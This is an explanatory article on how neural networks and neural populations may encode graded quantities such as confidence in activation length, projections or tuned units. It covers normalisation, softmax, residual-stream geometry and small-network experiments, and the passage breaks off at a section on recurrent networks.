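# How neural networks encode confidence, salience and other graded quantities in their activations

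## What a graded quantity is and how activations can carry it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and for any input each unit holds a number called its activation. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, including what information these numbers carry. Much of this work concerns categories, such as whether a text is in French or whether a photograph contains a dog. A graded quantity instead has many possible values, and the values have an order. If a network's output depends on a graded quantity, something in its activations must vary with that quantity.

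Confidence is a graded quantity, since a network can favour an answer slightly or overwhelmingly. Salience is how much an input, or some property of it, stands out or matters to the task. Urgency is how soon a situation calls for action. Difficulty is how hard a problem is, which an experimenter can measure by counting how often people or models get it wrong. Salience and urgency have no similarly ready measure, so studies of them tend to rely on human ratings or on labels the experimenter assigns.

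### The different things called confidence

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. But papers on large language models (LLMs), the networks that generate text, use the word for several quantities that differ in practice.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns an output probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens at 0.9 each has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length by taking its T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here gives 0.9 again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class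 Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that output probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction; researchers have to elicit or interpret any other.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, for example "I am 80% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether such a statement reflects only the token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

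The chance of being correct is a property of the answers, and it can only be measured over many of them because each one is either right or wrong. A confidence score is calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

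Kumaran measured how far these quantities diverge. Four language models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and rated their confidence. Later each model saw its own answer again and either committed to it or said "I don't know". The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a right answer) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance. Calibrated output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while ratings on a scale of verbal labels reached only 0.53 to 0.65. The verbal ratings predicted whether the model would later commit better than they predicted whether it was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Output probability did not predict commitment better than correctness in seven of the eight. So a researcher looking for "confidence"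 in a network's activations has to choose which of these quantities to look for, and a search for verbal confidence may find something closer to readiness to commit.

Studies also reach conflicting conclusions about which signal is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several of these conclusions and shows that the better signal can change with the measurement method, even for the same answers.

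### Length, direction and projection

The activation vector is the list of numbers a layer's units hold for one input or token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers usually read it from the residual stream. The residual stream is a vector at each token to which every layer adds its output.

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations are 3 and 4. The length, or norm, of the vector (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the relative pattern across the units and discards the overall size. A projection is the dot product of the vector with a fixed unit direction, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The projection of (3, 4) is 3 onto (1, 0), 5 (the full length) onto (0.6, 0.8), and 0 onto (0.8, −0.6).

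A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a quantity from frozen activations. It gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted activations, so its output is a projection, apart from scale and a constant. The usual score for a graded target is R², the share of the variation in the true quantity that the predictions account for. Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a probe that gets the order right but the spacing wrong can have a perfect rank correlation and a poor R². Researchers use AUROC when the target has two values, such as correct and incorrect. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) cautions that a probe may separate categories perfectly even if no single consistent direction leads from one to another.

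### Three codes

Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 2. The activations could register the change in any of these ways:

| Code | Value 1 | Value 2 | Length | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length code | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 5 → 10 | the overall size |
| Line code | (3, 4, 1) | (3, 4, 2) | 5.10 → 5.39 | the projection onto (0, 0, 1) |
| Tuned code | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 → 1 | which unit is active |

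In a length code, the quantity sets the length of the whole vector but not its direction, so the direction can carry something else, such as which answer the network favours. Suppose (3, 4) and (4, −3) represent two different answers held with equal confidence. Doubling the confidence gives (6, 8) and (8, −6). Projecting onto a single fixed direction does not reliably recover the confidence. For example, the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) rises from 5 to 10 for the first answer but stays at 0 for the second.

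In a line code, the quantity sets the vector's projection onto one fixed direction, whatever else the vector holds. The vector's length usually changes too, but as a side effect. In the table, the length grows by less than 6% while the quantity doubles, and it would fall if the third entry rose from −2 to −1.

In a tuned code, each unit or feature responds most to one range of values, so which ones are active indicates the value. Three units might cover low, medium and high difficulty. The ranges usually overlap, so a value between low and medium would partly activate two units, as in (0.7, 0.7, 0). With many overlapping ranges, the activation vector traces a curve as the value increases, and language models encode some quantities along such curves.

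We cannot always tell the codes apart from a given set of data. For example, if every activation vector points the same way, each vector's length equals its projection onto that direction. Distinguishing a length code from a line code requires inputs whose content varies, or interventions that change length and direction independently.

### What "magnitude" refers to

Researchers often say that direction encodes the concept and magnitude encodes its strength. This could describe a length code, if "magnitude" means the length of the whole activation vector, or a line code, if it means the size of the vector's component along the concept's direction.

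The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and it treats a feature's magnitude as a distance along that feature's direction. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), restates a formulation he and his colleagues gave two years earlier. Each feature has a direction W and a magnitude x, and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. Similarly, Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, define a two-valued concept as a unit vector. Because the length of a unit vector is fixed, any degree has to come from how far an activation extends along it.

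The length of the whole vector depends on all the features together. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "outdoors" has (0, 1). A photograph with dog at 3 and outdoors at 4 gives (3, 4), which has length 5. If outdoors rises to 8, the length grows to about 8.5, although dog is still at 3. A projection onto one feature's direction can also pick up other features when their directions are not at right angles to it. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles. If "outdoors" had the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead, an outdoor scene at strength 5 with no dog in it would also give (3, 4), and its projection onto the dog direction would be 3.

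Papers use "magnitude" in different senses. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), it is the length of the whole vector. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), it is the size of one feature's component. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use it for the absolute size of each coordinate, under the heading "Sign encodes content, magnitude encodes confidence". They replaced every coordinate of the final activation vector with its sign, so that (3, 4, −1) would become (1, 1, −1), and the four models they tested kept 56–94% of their top-5 accuracy in predicting the next token. This replacement gives all vectors the same length but also changes their directions, so the result is little evidence about whether length encodes anything. Next-token accuracy also doesn't measure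 confidence in any of the senses above.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes work almost as well on activations rescaled to unit length as on raw ones, while probes given only the length perform near chance. For the concepts tested, this is good evidence against a length code, in which the activation vector's length carries the quantity. It is not evidence against a line code, in which the vector's projection onto a fixed direction carries the quantity, because rescaling preserves much of the difference between projections. For example, the vectors (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 2) have projections of 1 and 2 onto the third axis, and after rescaling to unit length these are still different, at 0.20 and 0.37.

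Moving farther along a feature direction does not always mean "more of the concept". Olah's definition requires that scaling a feature change only its intensity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that break this rule because their coordinate encodes a value rather than an intensity. If a direction encodes a cosine, doubling 0.4 gives 0.8, which is a different cosine rather than a stronger 0.4. Doubling again gives 1.6, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. This is still a line code by the definitions used here, since the quantity sets the projection.

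Researchers have not settled on how strongly to state the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, and they propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and data set. Changing only the feature can change the result. For example, linear probes on a network trained on games of Othello reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, and 99% when classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone".

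The strong version has counterexamples, including one that depends on magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. If each position in the sequence had its own set of directions, swapping the contents of those directions should have changed the token that the network repeated there. In networks with 48 or 64 units, such swaps never worked. Subtracting one token's learned vector and adding another's, at a scale specific to the position, worked 83% and 87% of the time. These networks stored the tokens at different scales within one sum, while networks with 512 units or more did give each position its own directions. Because the scale applies to each token's contribution, even this counterexample is not a length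 code as the table defines it.

### Average activation and pattern in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long worked with a similar contrast. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records the BOLD signal, a measure of blood oxygenation that follows neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes two ways to analyse this signal. Activation-based analysis averages it over a region and tests whether the average differs between conditions. Information-based analysis tests whether the pattern across the voxels differs. An average is not quite a vector length (the vector (3, −3) has average 0 and length 4.2), but both discard which units supply the activity. Neither can distinguish the two values in the table's tuned code, whose average is one third at both. In an early demonstration of what averages can miss, Haxby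 and colleagues could still tell faces from other objects by the pattern in the visual cortex after leaving out the area that earlier work, based on averages, had identified as the specialised face region.

Na, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, found that task difficulty changed the pattern of brain activity but not its average level. Their 24 participants saw a cloud of moving dots for a fifth of a second and judged whether it moved clockwise or counterclockwise of a reference direction, which was harder at smaller angles. In the first experiment, when trials of equal difficulty were grouped in blocks, accuracy was 60.9% at 3°, 77.4% at 9° and 87.3% at 15°. The average signal did not change significantly with difficulty in any of the seven visual regions (every F below 2.7, every p above 0.05). The same was true in a second experiment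 with an easy 80° condition, and in 42 further regions that earlier studies had linked to difficulty. The researchers then correlated voxel patterns between blocks. In all seven visual regions, patterns were more similar between blocks of the same difficulty than between blocks of different difficulty (t above 4.5 in the first experiment and above 8.1 in the second).

A correlation ignores the mean and overall scale of the patterns it compares, so a uniform rise in activity cannot explain this result. The angle of the motion might explain it, because difficulty and angle are the same variable in this design and the voxels may have encoded only the angle rather than the difficulty of the judgement. The average was also not flat in every region, since the blocked trials gave suggestive signs of an effect in parts of the frontal lobe.

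Other quantities do affect average activity. *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* (Pamplona, Sulzer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed scans of 41 people whose fingers a robot had moved, and found that average activity in sensorimotor areas was higher for larger movements. Pattern analysis found information about the movements in a wider set of regions.

Ritchie and colleagues' main point is that finding information in a pattern does not establish that the brain uses it. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than from the motion area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode motion direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction for artificial networks. A probe can show that a layer's activations carry a quantity linearly, but showing that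 the rest of the network uses it requires intervening on those activations.

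## What readouts and normalisation let vector length do

Whether a network can use the length of an activation vector depends on the operations that follow. Some pass a change in length through to their output, and others cancel it. Simple algebra shows which happens for the most common operations.

### Softmax turns length into confidence

A classifier or language model usually ends by multiplying its last activation vector by a matrix of output weights. The result is a list of logits, one score z for each possible answer. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

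pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

If nothing normalises the activation vector and the output layer has no biases, doubling the vector's length doubles every logit. Logits of (2, 1, 0) become (4, 2, 0), which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and leaves the answers in the same order. The distribution sharpens because the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so doubling the logits squares that ratio. In this example, the first answer goes from 2.7 times as likely as the second to 7.4 times.

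A length code suits this output layer because direction selects the answer and length sets the confidence. A line code is harder to use here because no single direction can sharpen whichever answer is leading. Moving along a fixed direction adds the same values to the logits whatever the answer is. If it adds more to answer A's logit than to answer B's, it raises the network's confidence when A is ahead and lowers it when B is. If it adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels it.

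Length can matter in earlier layers too. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Doubling the input to a ReLU layer without biases doubles its output, so in a network built only from such layers, it also doubles the logits. With biases, changing the length can change the answer as well as the confidence. For example, if the activations contribute (1, 0) to the logits and the biases add (0, 2), the logits are (1, 2) and the second answer leads. Tripling the activations changes the logits to (3, 2), so the first answer leads.

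### LayerNorm and RMSNorm cancel length

Most language models rescale the activation vector before the output weights multiply it. One common method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to LayerNorm. It divides a vector x of n entries by its root mean square:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

This is the vector's length divided by √n. Multiplying x by a positive constant c multiplies every square by c², so RMS(cx) = c·RMS(x). The constant then cancels:

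cx / RMS(cx) = cx / (c·RMS(x)) = x / RMS(x)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have root mean squares of 3.54 and 7.07, and normalisation turns both into (0.85, 1.13).

LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation σ. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) gives the corresponding proof that multiplying x by a positive constant c doesn't change the output. The mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so (cx − cμ)/(cσ) = (x − μ)/σ. The constant has to be positive in both proofs because a negative one would flip the signs of the output.

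A layer that receives only the normalised vector therefore computes the same thing for x and for cx. Both methods then multiply each entry by a learned gain, but this can't restore the difference between inputs because the gains are the same for every input. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the gains, the biases and the subtraction of the mean can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be, because the divisor differs from input to input.

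In practice the cancellation is slightly inexact, because implementations add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes LayerNorm's output as independent of scale only if one ignores ε. With ε at 0.00001 and a standard deviation of 1, doubling the vector changes the output by less than 0.001%. The constant matters only when a vector's entries are all nearly equal, under LayerNorm, or all nearly zero, under RMSNorm.

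Batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, standardises each unit by that unit's mean and standard deviation across many inputs. Doubling all the inputs leaves the outputs unchanged, but doubling only one changes its output. Ba and colleagues include this property in their comparison of normalisation methods. Length can therefore still distinguish one image from another after batch normalisation, so a finding about length in an image network may not carry over to a language model.

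The other two codes still work after LayerNorm and RMSNorm, although normalisation changes what a line code represents. For example, if the third entry of a vector carries the quantity, (3, 4, 1) and (6, 8, 2) have projections of 1 and 2 onto the third axis, but RMSNorm gives the same output for both. The next layer receives the size of the third entry relative to the rest of the vector, so a larger projection has no effect if the other entries have grown in proportion.

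For the same reason, a network can make the length of one part of a vector matter by keeping another part constant. Doubling the first two entries of (3, 4, 5) gives (6, 8, 5). When both vectors are rescaled to unit length, the third entry is 0.71 in the first and 0.45 in the second, and a later layer can use the difference. By the definitions used here, this is not a length code, because the direction of the whole vector has changed.

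### Length as resistance to later updates

In a transformer, length can still matter after normalisation has hidden it from each layer, because the residual stream itself may keep its length. Each transformer layer contains two modules, an attention module that moves information between tokens and a feedforward network that processes each token separately. In the most common design, a module reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

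new x = x + Module(Norm(x))

The module's output, or update, is the same for x and for 2x. Its effect on the stream's direction is not. Adding the update (1, 0) to (3, 4) gives (4, 4), which turns the vector by 8.1 degrees. Adding it to (6, 8) gives (7, 8), a turn of only 4.3 degrees. In general, if the stream has length r and the update has length u and lies at angle φ to the stream, the turn θ satisfies

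tan θ = u sin φ / (r + u cos φ)

When the stream vector is long, an update turns it by an angle roughly proportional to u/r, where u is the update's length and r is the stream's. An update in exactly the same direction as the stream doesn't turn it, however short the stream is.

A vector's length can decide the network's answer. Suppose the first axis favours answer A and the second favours B, and a module adds (1.5, 0). The vector (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4) and switches from B to A, while (6, 8) becomes (7.5, 8) and stays with B. Before the update, any layer that normalised its input would have treated the two vectors identically. Greater length here reduces the influence of later updates, which is close to an everyday sense of confidence. But it does so equally for everything in the vector, including content unrelated to the answer.

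Ba and colleagues describe a similar effect during training, when the direction of a weight vector is harder to change if its norm is large. The resistance described here occurs within a single pass through the network, but in both cases adding a vector of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

### Where transformers put the normalisation

How long a difference in vector length lasts depends on where the network normalises. The table shows the three placements that *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares. "Norm" means LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and "variance" means the variance of the residual stream's entries, which is close to the squared length divided by n when their mean is near zero.

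| Design | What each module does to the stream | Variance with depth in trained models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + Module(x)) | roughly constant | the original transformer |
| Pre-LN | x + Module(Norm(x)) | grows exponentially | GPT-2, Llama 3 |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(Module(Norm(x))) | grows roughly linearly | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

*Post-LN* resets a vector's length after every addition, so the vector cannot become steadily more resistant to change as it passes through the network. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), newer placements of layer normalisation have replaced it in modern transformers, and Pre-LN is now prevalent.

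*Pre-LN* doesn't rescale the stream or the module's output. Small updates barely change a long vector, but a module can also write an update large enough to overwhelm it. Earlier work found that variance grows linearly with depth in an untrained Pre-LN network. Kim and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters over its first 6.3 billion training tokens and found that the growth became exponential.

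*Peri-LN* also normalises each module's output, so all the updates from a given module have about the same length. Suppose every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream. An update turns the stream by 11.3 degrees when the stream has length 5, and by 5.7 degrees when it has length 10. The squared length grows by 1 with each update, so reaching length 5 from zero takes 25 updates and length 10 takes 100. The stream's resistance to turning therefore rises with depth for every input, whether or not the model is confident. Researchers who compare lengths across layers could mistake this growth for a change in the quantity they are studying.

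All three designs normalise the stream before applying the output weights, so the softmax route described above is unavailable, and doubling the final activation vector does not change the next-token probabilities. Apart from the learned gains, every vector has the same length when the output weights are applied, so a token's logit depends on the angle between the vector and that token's weights. Confidence at the output therefore has to come from direction. One way to reduce it is to add a component orthogonal to the output weights. Rescaled to unit length, (3, 4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (3, 4, 5) becomes (0.42, 0.57, 0.71). If the output weights for the third entry are zero, the logits shrink by 29% and the softmax gives a flatter distribution. Certain neurons in GPT-2 use this effect.

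Baroni and colleagues took trained GPT-2 models and replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, so that the layers no longer divided out vector length. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The resulting models' prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on a filtered set of texts was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model that kept LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token of a text normally grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than the vectors at other tokens. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The fine-tuning included a penalty on differences between tokens in the size of their final vectors, which would encourage this, but the researchers saw the same change in runs without the penalty. This fits the algebra, because a vector can grow very long with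 little harm to the network's predictions while every layer divides the length away, but its length has to be limited once the division is gone.

### Total activity as certainty in populations of neurons

In theoretical neuroscience, the assumptions behind probabilistic population codes imply that a longer vector means greater certainty, which this algebra alone does not. In such a code, the joint activity of many neurons represents a probability distribution over a stimulus, including how uncertain it is, rather than a single best estimate.

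Let s be the stimulus, such as the orientation of a bar in degrees. Neuron i has a preferred value sᵢ, and its average number of spikes falls off on either side of that value along a bell curve:

fᵢ(s) = g · exp(−(s − sᵢ)² / 2w²)

Here w is the tuning width and g is a gain shared by all the neurons. The gain is higher when the stimulus is more reliable, for instance when the image has more contrast. The spike count rᵢ varies randomly around this average. The theory assumes it follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of a count rᵢ is fᵢ^rᵢ · e^(−fᵢ) / rᵢ!.

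If the neurons vary independently, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. Leaving out terms that don't depend on s, the log-probability of all the counts together is

Σ rᵢ ln fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s)

If the preferred values cover the range evenly and closely, the second sum is the same for every s and drops out as well. Substituting the bell curve into the first sum leaves

−Σ rᵢ (s − sᵢ)² / 2w²

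Now let R be the total spike count, Σ rᵢ, and let ŝ be the average preferred value weighted by spikes, Σ rᵢsᵢ / R. Completing the square turns the expression into

−R (s − ŝ)² / 2w²

plus a term without s. This is the logarithm of a normal distribution with mean ŝ and standard deviation w/√R. If all stimulus values were equally likely beforehand, it is also the posterior distribution, the probability of each stimulus value given the spikes. With a tuning width of 10 degrees, 25 spikes give a standard deviation of 2 degrees and 100 spikes give 1 degree. The gain g has dropped out, so a downstream circuit doesn't need to know the contrast of the image. The spike count already supplies the certainty.

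Suppose only three neurons fire, with preferred values of −10, 0 and 10 degrees. Spike counts of (5, 15, 5) give an estimate of 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Counts of (20, 60, 20) give the same estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and counts of (5, 5, 15) give an estimate of 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. The spikes in (12, 1, 12) are much more spread out than those in (5, 15, 5), but both give the same distribution, because their means are equal and, under these assumptions, certainty depends only on the total count.

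Multiplying the gain scales the average response without changing its direction, so this is a length code. It is also a line code, because a linear probe with equal weights recovers the total spike count exactly, and with evenly spaced neurons the average total depends on the gain but not on the stimulus. The previous section's example of a length code that a single projection could not recover relied on negative activations, and spike counts are never negative.

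*Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017) summarises earlier work by Ma and colleagues showing that a linear combination of the responses is enough to combine evidence in this code. If vision supplies 100 spikes centred on 0 degrees and touch supplies 25 centred on 5 degrees, adding the two populations gives 125 spikes centred on 1 degree, with a standard deviation of 0.89. This is the optimal combination, with the more reliable sense counting four times as much. A transformer similarly adds an update to a vector in the residual stream and then normalises the sum, so the longer vector counts for more. The Poisson assumption makes that weight equal to reliability in the neural code, but a transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee this.

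The formula w/√R depends on every assumption in the derivation. If the neurons share random fluctuations, extra spikes can repeat the same error, and the formula overstates the certainty. Prior knowledge also narrows the posterior without adding any spikes. For example, with a normal prior whose standard deviation is 2 degrees, 25 spikes give a posterior standard deviation of 1.4 degrees instead of 2.

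The assumption that reliability only multiplies the responses is the most doubtful. According to Orhan and Ma, it probably holds for the effect of contrast on orientation tuning in the visual cortex, but experiments contradict it in two other cases. In the first, which involves moving dots, coherence (the share of dots that move together) changes the neurons' baseline activity as well as their gain. Baseline spikes add to the total without indicating a direction, so the total no longer measures certainty. In the second, contrast changes the speed a neuron prefers, so the same pattern of activity can stand for different speeds at different contrasts.

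*Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes a rival account, in which the average spike count encodes the stimulus feature and the variability of the gain encodes its reliability. Noise in an image's orientation would then change how much a neuron's gain fluctuates, but not necessarily its average response. If so, average total activity could stay constant while certainty falls.

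Even when reliability only multiplies the inputs, how a network encodes it depends on the readout. A linear readout of the stimulus is a weighted sum, so doubling all the activations would turn an estimate of 4 degrees into 8. The formula for ŝ avoids this by dividing by the total. Orhan and Ma trained small networks and found that, with a linear readout and tasks where the correct answer did not depend on the input gain, the hidden layer encoded uncertainty in how sparse its activity was, while its average activity stayed roughly level. With a readout that divided by total activity, the hidden layer encoded uncertainty in its average activity instead.

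## Small networks trained on controlled tasks

Researchers have to train a network to find out which of the algebraically possible codes it adopts. If the network is small and built for a single task, they can set the quantity on every trial and inspect every unit. Small networks have learned to represent certainty by how many units are active, and a token's position by the scale of its contribution to a sum.

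### Perceptual tasks with adjustable reliability

Orhan and Ma trained networks on tasks that psychologists use to study perception. The inputs were populations of noisy neurons like those in the previous section, usually 50 for each stimulus. Each population's reliability depended on a gain that changed from trial to trial. The inputs fed one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs. In tasks with a numerical answer, the output was a weighted sum of the hidden activations, and training reduced the squared error between this output and the true value. The networks received no feedback about uncertainty.

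In the cue-combination task, both populations respond to the same stimulus, whose value the network has to estimate. Orhan and Ma trained one network only on trials where both gains were 5 or both were 25, so the two populations were always equally reliable. They then tested it with gains that differed by up to a factor of five and with slightly conflicting stimuli. The network gave more weight to the more reliable population, as it should. After only 50 training examples, its error was 10.9% above that of the optimal estimator.

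A network could weigh its inputs correctly and still keep only the resulting estimate, since squared error measures only how accurate the estimate is. To test whether the hidden layer also kept the uncertainty, Orhan and Ma froze a trained hidden layer and placed it in a larger network that also received input from a third population. They trained only the remaining weights to estimate a stimulus from all three populations.

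This task requires knowing how certain the first two cues are. Suppose they jointly indicate 0 degrees, and the third cue indicates 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. If the joint estimate also has a standard deviation of 2, the best answer is 1.5 degrees. If its standard deviation is 1, the best answer is 0.6. A frozen layer that held only the estimate of 0 could not distinguish these cases. The combined networks performed nearly optimally, even when the frozen layer came from a task in which the best estimate doesn't depend on the relative reliability of the inputs.

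But Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) point out in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that a layer that copied its inputs would also pass this test, because the inputs contain everything needed to work out the uncertainty. They trained similar networks and then trained separate decoders on the hidden activations. The decoders could recover the uncertainty, but they could also recover the original inputs about as well as from a layer that copied them. A layer that kept only an estimate and its uncertainty would have lost much of that detail.

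Kalburge and Lengyel also trained networks on only the two lowest of five gains and tested them on the higher ones. By the end of training, especially in cue combination, the hidden layer supported little more than a good estimate with a fixed uncertainty. So the frozen-layer test shows that information about certainty is present for the gains it covers, but not that the network computed certainty as a separate quantity.

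### Certainty as sparse activity

In some of Orhan and Ma's tasks, the layer's average activity stayed level as the input increased. If the layer had copied its input, average activity would have risen too, so copying can't explain the form this information took.

One of these was coordinate transformation. The network receives an object's position relative to the eye and the eye's position relative to the head, and must output their sum, which is the object's position relative to the head. If an object is 10 degrees to the right of the gaze and the eyes point 5 degrees to the left, the answer is 5 degrees to the right, whatever the gain. But if a higher gain doubled every hidden activation, a weighted sum of those activations would also double, apart from its bias.

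The trained network avoided this by making its hidden activity sparser as the gain rose. Orhan and Ma measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most units are near zero and a few are far above it. Across trials, average input activity correlated with the sparsity of the hidden layer (0.81), but not significantly with the hidden layer's average activity (0.09).

A layer of three units is enough to show how this works. Suppose that, for a fixed stimulus, each unit multiplies the gain by a weight, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero:

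| Unit | Weight | Bias | Activation at gain 1 | Activation at gain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The average activation is 1 at both gains, but the number of active units falls from three at low gain to one at high gain. The average weight is negative and the average bias is positive, as Orhan and Ma also found in the trained network. Positive biases keep many units active at low gain. As the gain rises, the negative weights switch more units off, and the remaining units respond more strongly.

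Orhan and Ma also derived an approximate formula for this balance. They treated the total inputs to the hidden units as draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

m = gμ + μ_b

s² = g²σ² + σ_b²

Here g is the gain, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted input at a gain of 1, and μ_b and σ_b are those of the biases. The average hidden activation is then

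m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The share of active units is Φ(m/s).

When μ = −0.5, σ = 1, μ_b = 1 and σ_b = 2, raising the gain from 1 to 3 reduces the share of active units from 59% to 44% and raises the average activation of the active units from 2.0 to 2.7. The average over all units barely changes, from 1.16 to 1.20. If μ, μ_b and σ_b are all zero, half the units are active at either gain, and the average over all units triples.

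As certainty rises in the three-unit example, activity goes from equal in all three units to present in only one. This changes the vector's direction and increases its length from 1.7 to 3, while the average stays at 1. A researcher who measured only length might infer a length code and miss the change in direction.

This arrangement is closer to a tuned code, since some units are active mainly at low gain and others mainly at high gain. Unlike in a simple tuned code, the stimulus also affects which units are active. In the trained network, a higher gain made each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of stimuli, so both the number and the identity of the active units were informative.

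The correlation of 0.81 is with average input activity, which is only a rough measure of certainty in this task. The answer is the sum of two estimates, so their variances add. With the earlier tuning width of 10 degrees and no prior knowledge, the answer has a standard deviation of 2 degrees if each population supplies 50 spikes, but 3.3 degrees if one supplies 90 and the other 10, even though the total is the same.

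### How the code depends on the task and the readout

In other tasks, the right answer does depend on the gain. One is causal inference, where the network must judge whether two signals, such as a sight and a sound, came from the same source. Readings 4 degrees apart could easily come from one source if each has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, but they suggest separate sources if each has a standard deviation of 1 degree.

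The output here is a probability, and the evidence behind it grows roughly in proportion to the gain, so the hidden layer does not have to cancel the gain. In the networks trained on causal inference, average weights and biases were close to zero, and average hidden activity rose with the gain while sparsity changed little. A higher gain mostly scaled up each unit's responses without changing which stimuli it responded to most strongly, as a length code requires.

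Results on Orhan and Ma's seven main tasks followed this division. Sparsity rose with the gain in cue combination, coordinate transformation, tracking a changing signal, and sorting orientations into two overlapping categories. Average activity rose instead in causal inference, searching for a target among distractors, and identifying the components of a mixture such as an odour. The division is a matter of degree, because how strongly the answer depends on the gain can vary between tasks.

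The readout matters as well. For three of the tasks where sparsity had carried certainty, Orhan and Ma replaced the weighted sum with one divided by total hidden activity:

estimate = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i and wᵢ is its output weight. The division cancels overall scale, so the hidden layer's average activity no longer has to stay constant. After training with this readout, the input weights were spread roughly evenly around zero, and average activity, rather than sparsity, carried certainty.

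The tasks and their correct answers were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the readout can determine the code. This readout ignores overall scale, but another, such as the one in the three-cue network, could use scale as a measure of certainty.

These findings about sparsity apply to inputs where reliability changes only the neurons' gain. Orhan and Ma also trained cue-combination networks on inputs where reliability changed the neurons' baseline activity or preferred stimulus. Those networks still performed close to optimally, but Orhan and Ma's account of the sparse code doesn't cover them.

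### Sequences stored at different scales

In the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, scale instead encodes a token's position in a sequence, a quantity that is discrete but ordered. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, its state, after each one. These networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, so the state had to hold the whole sequence when the input ended.

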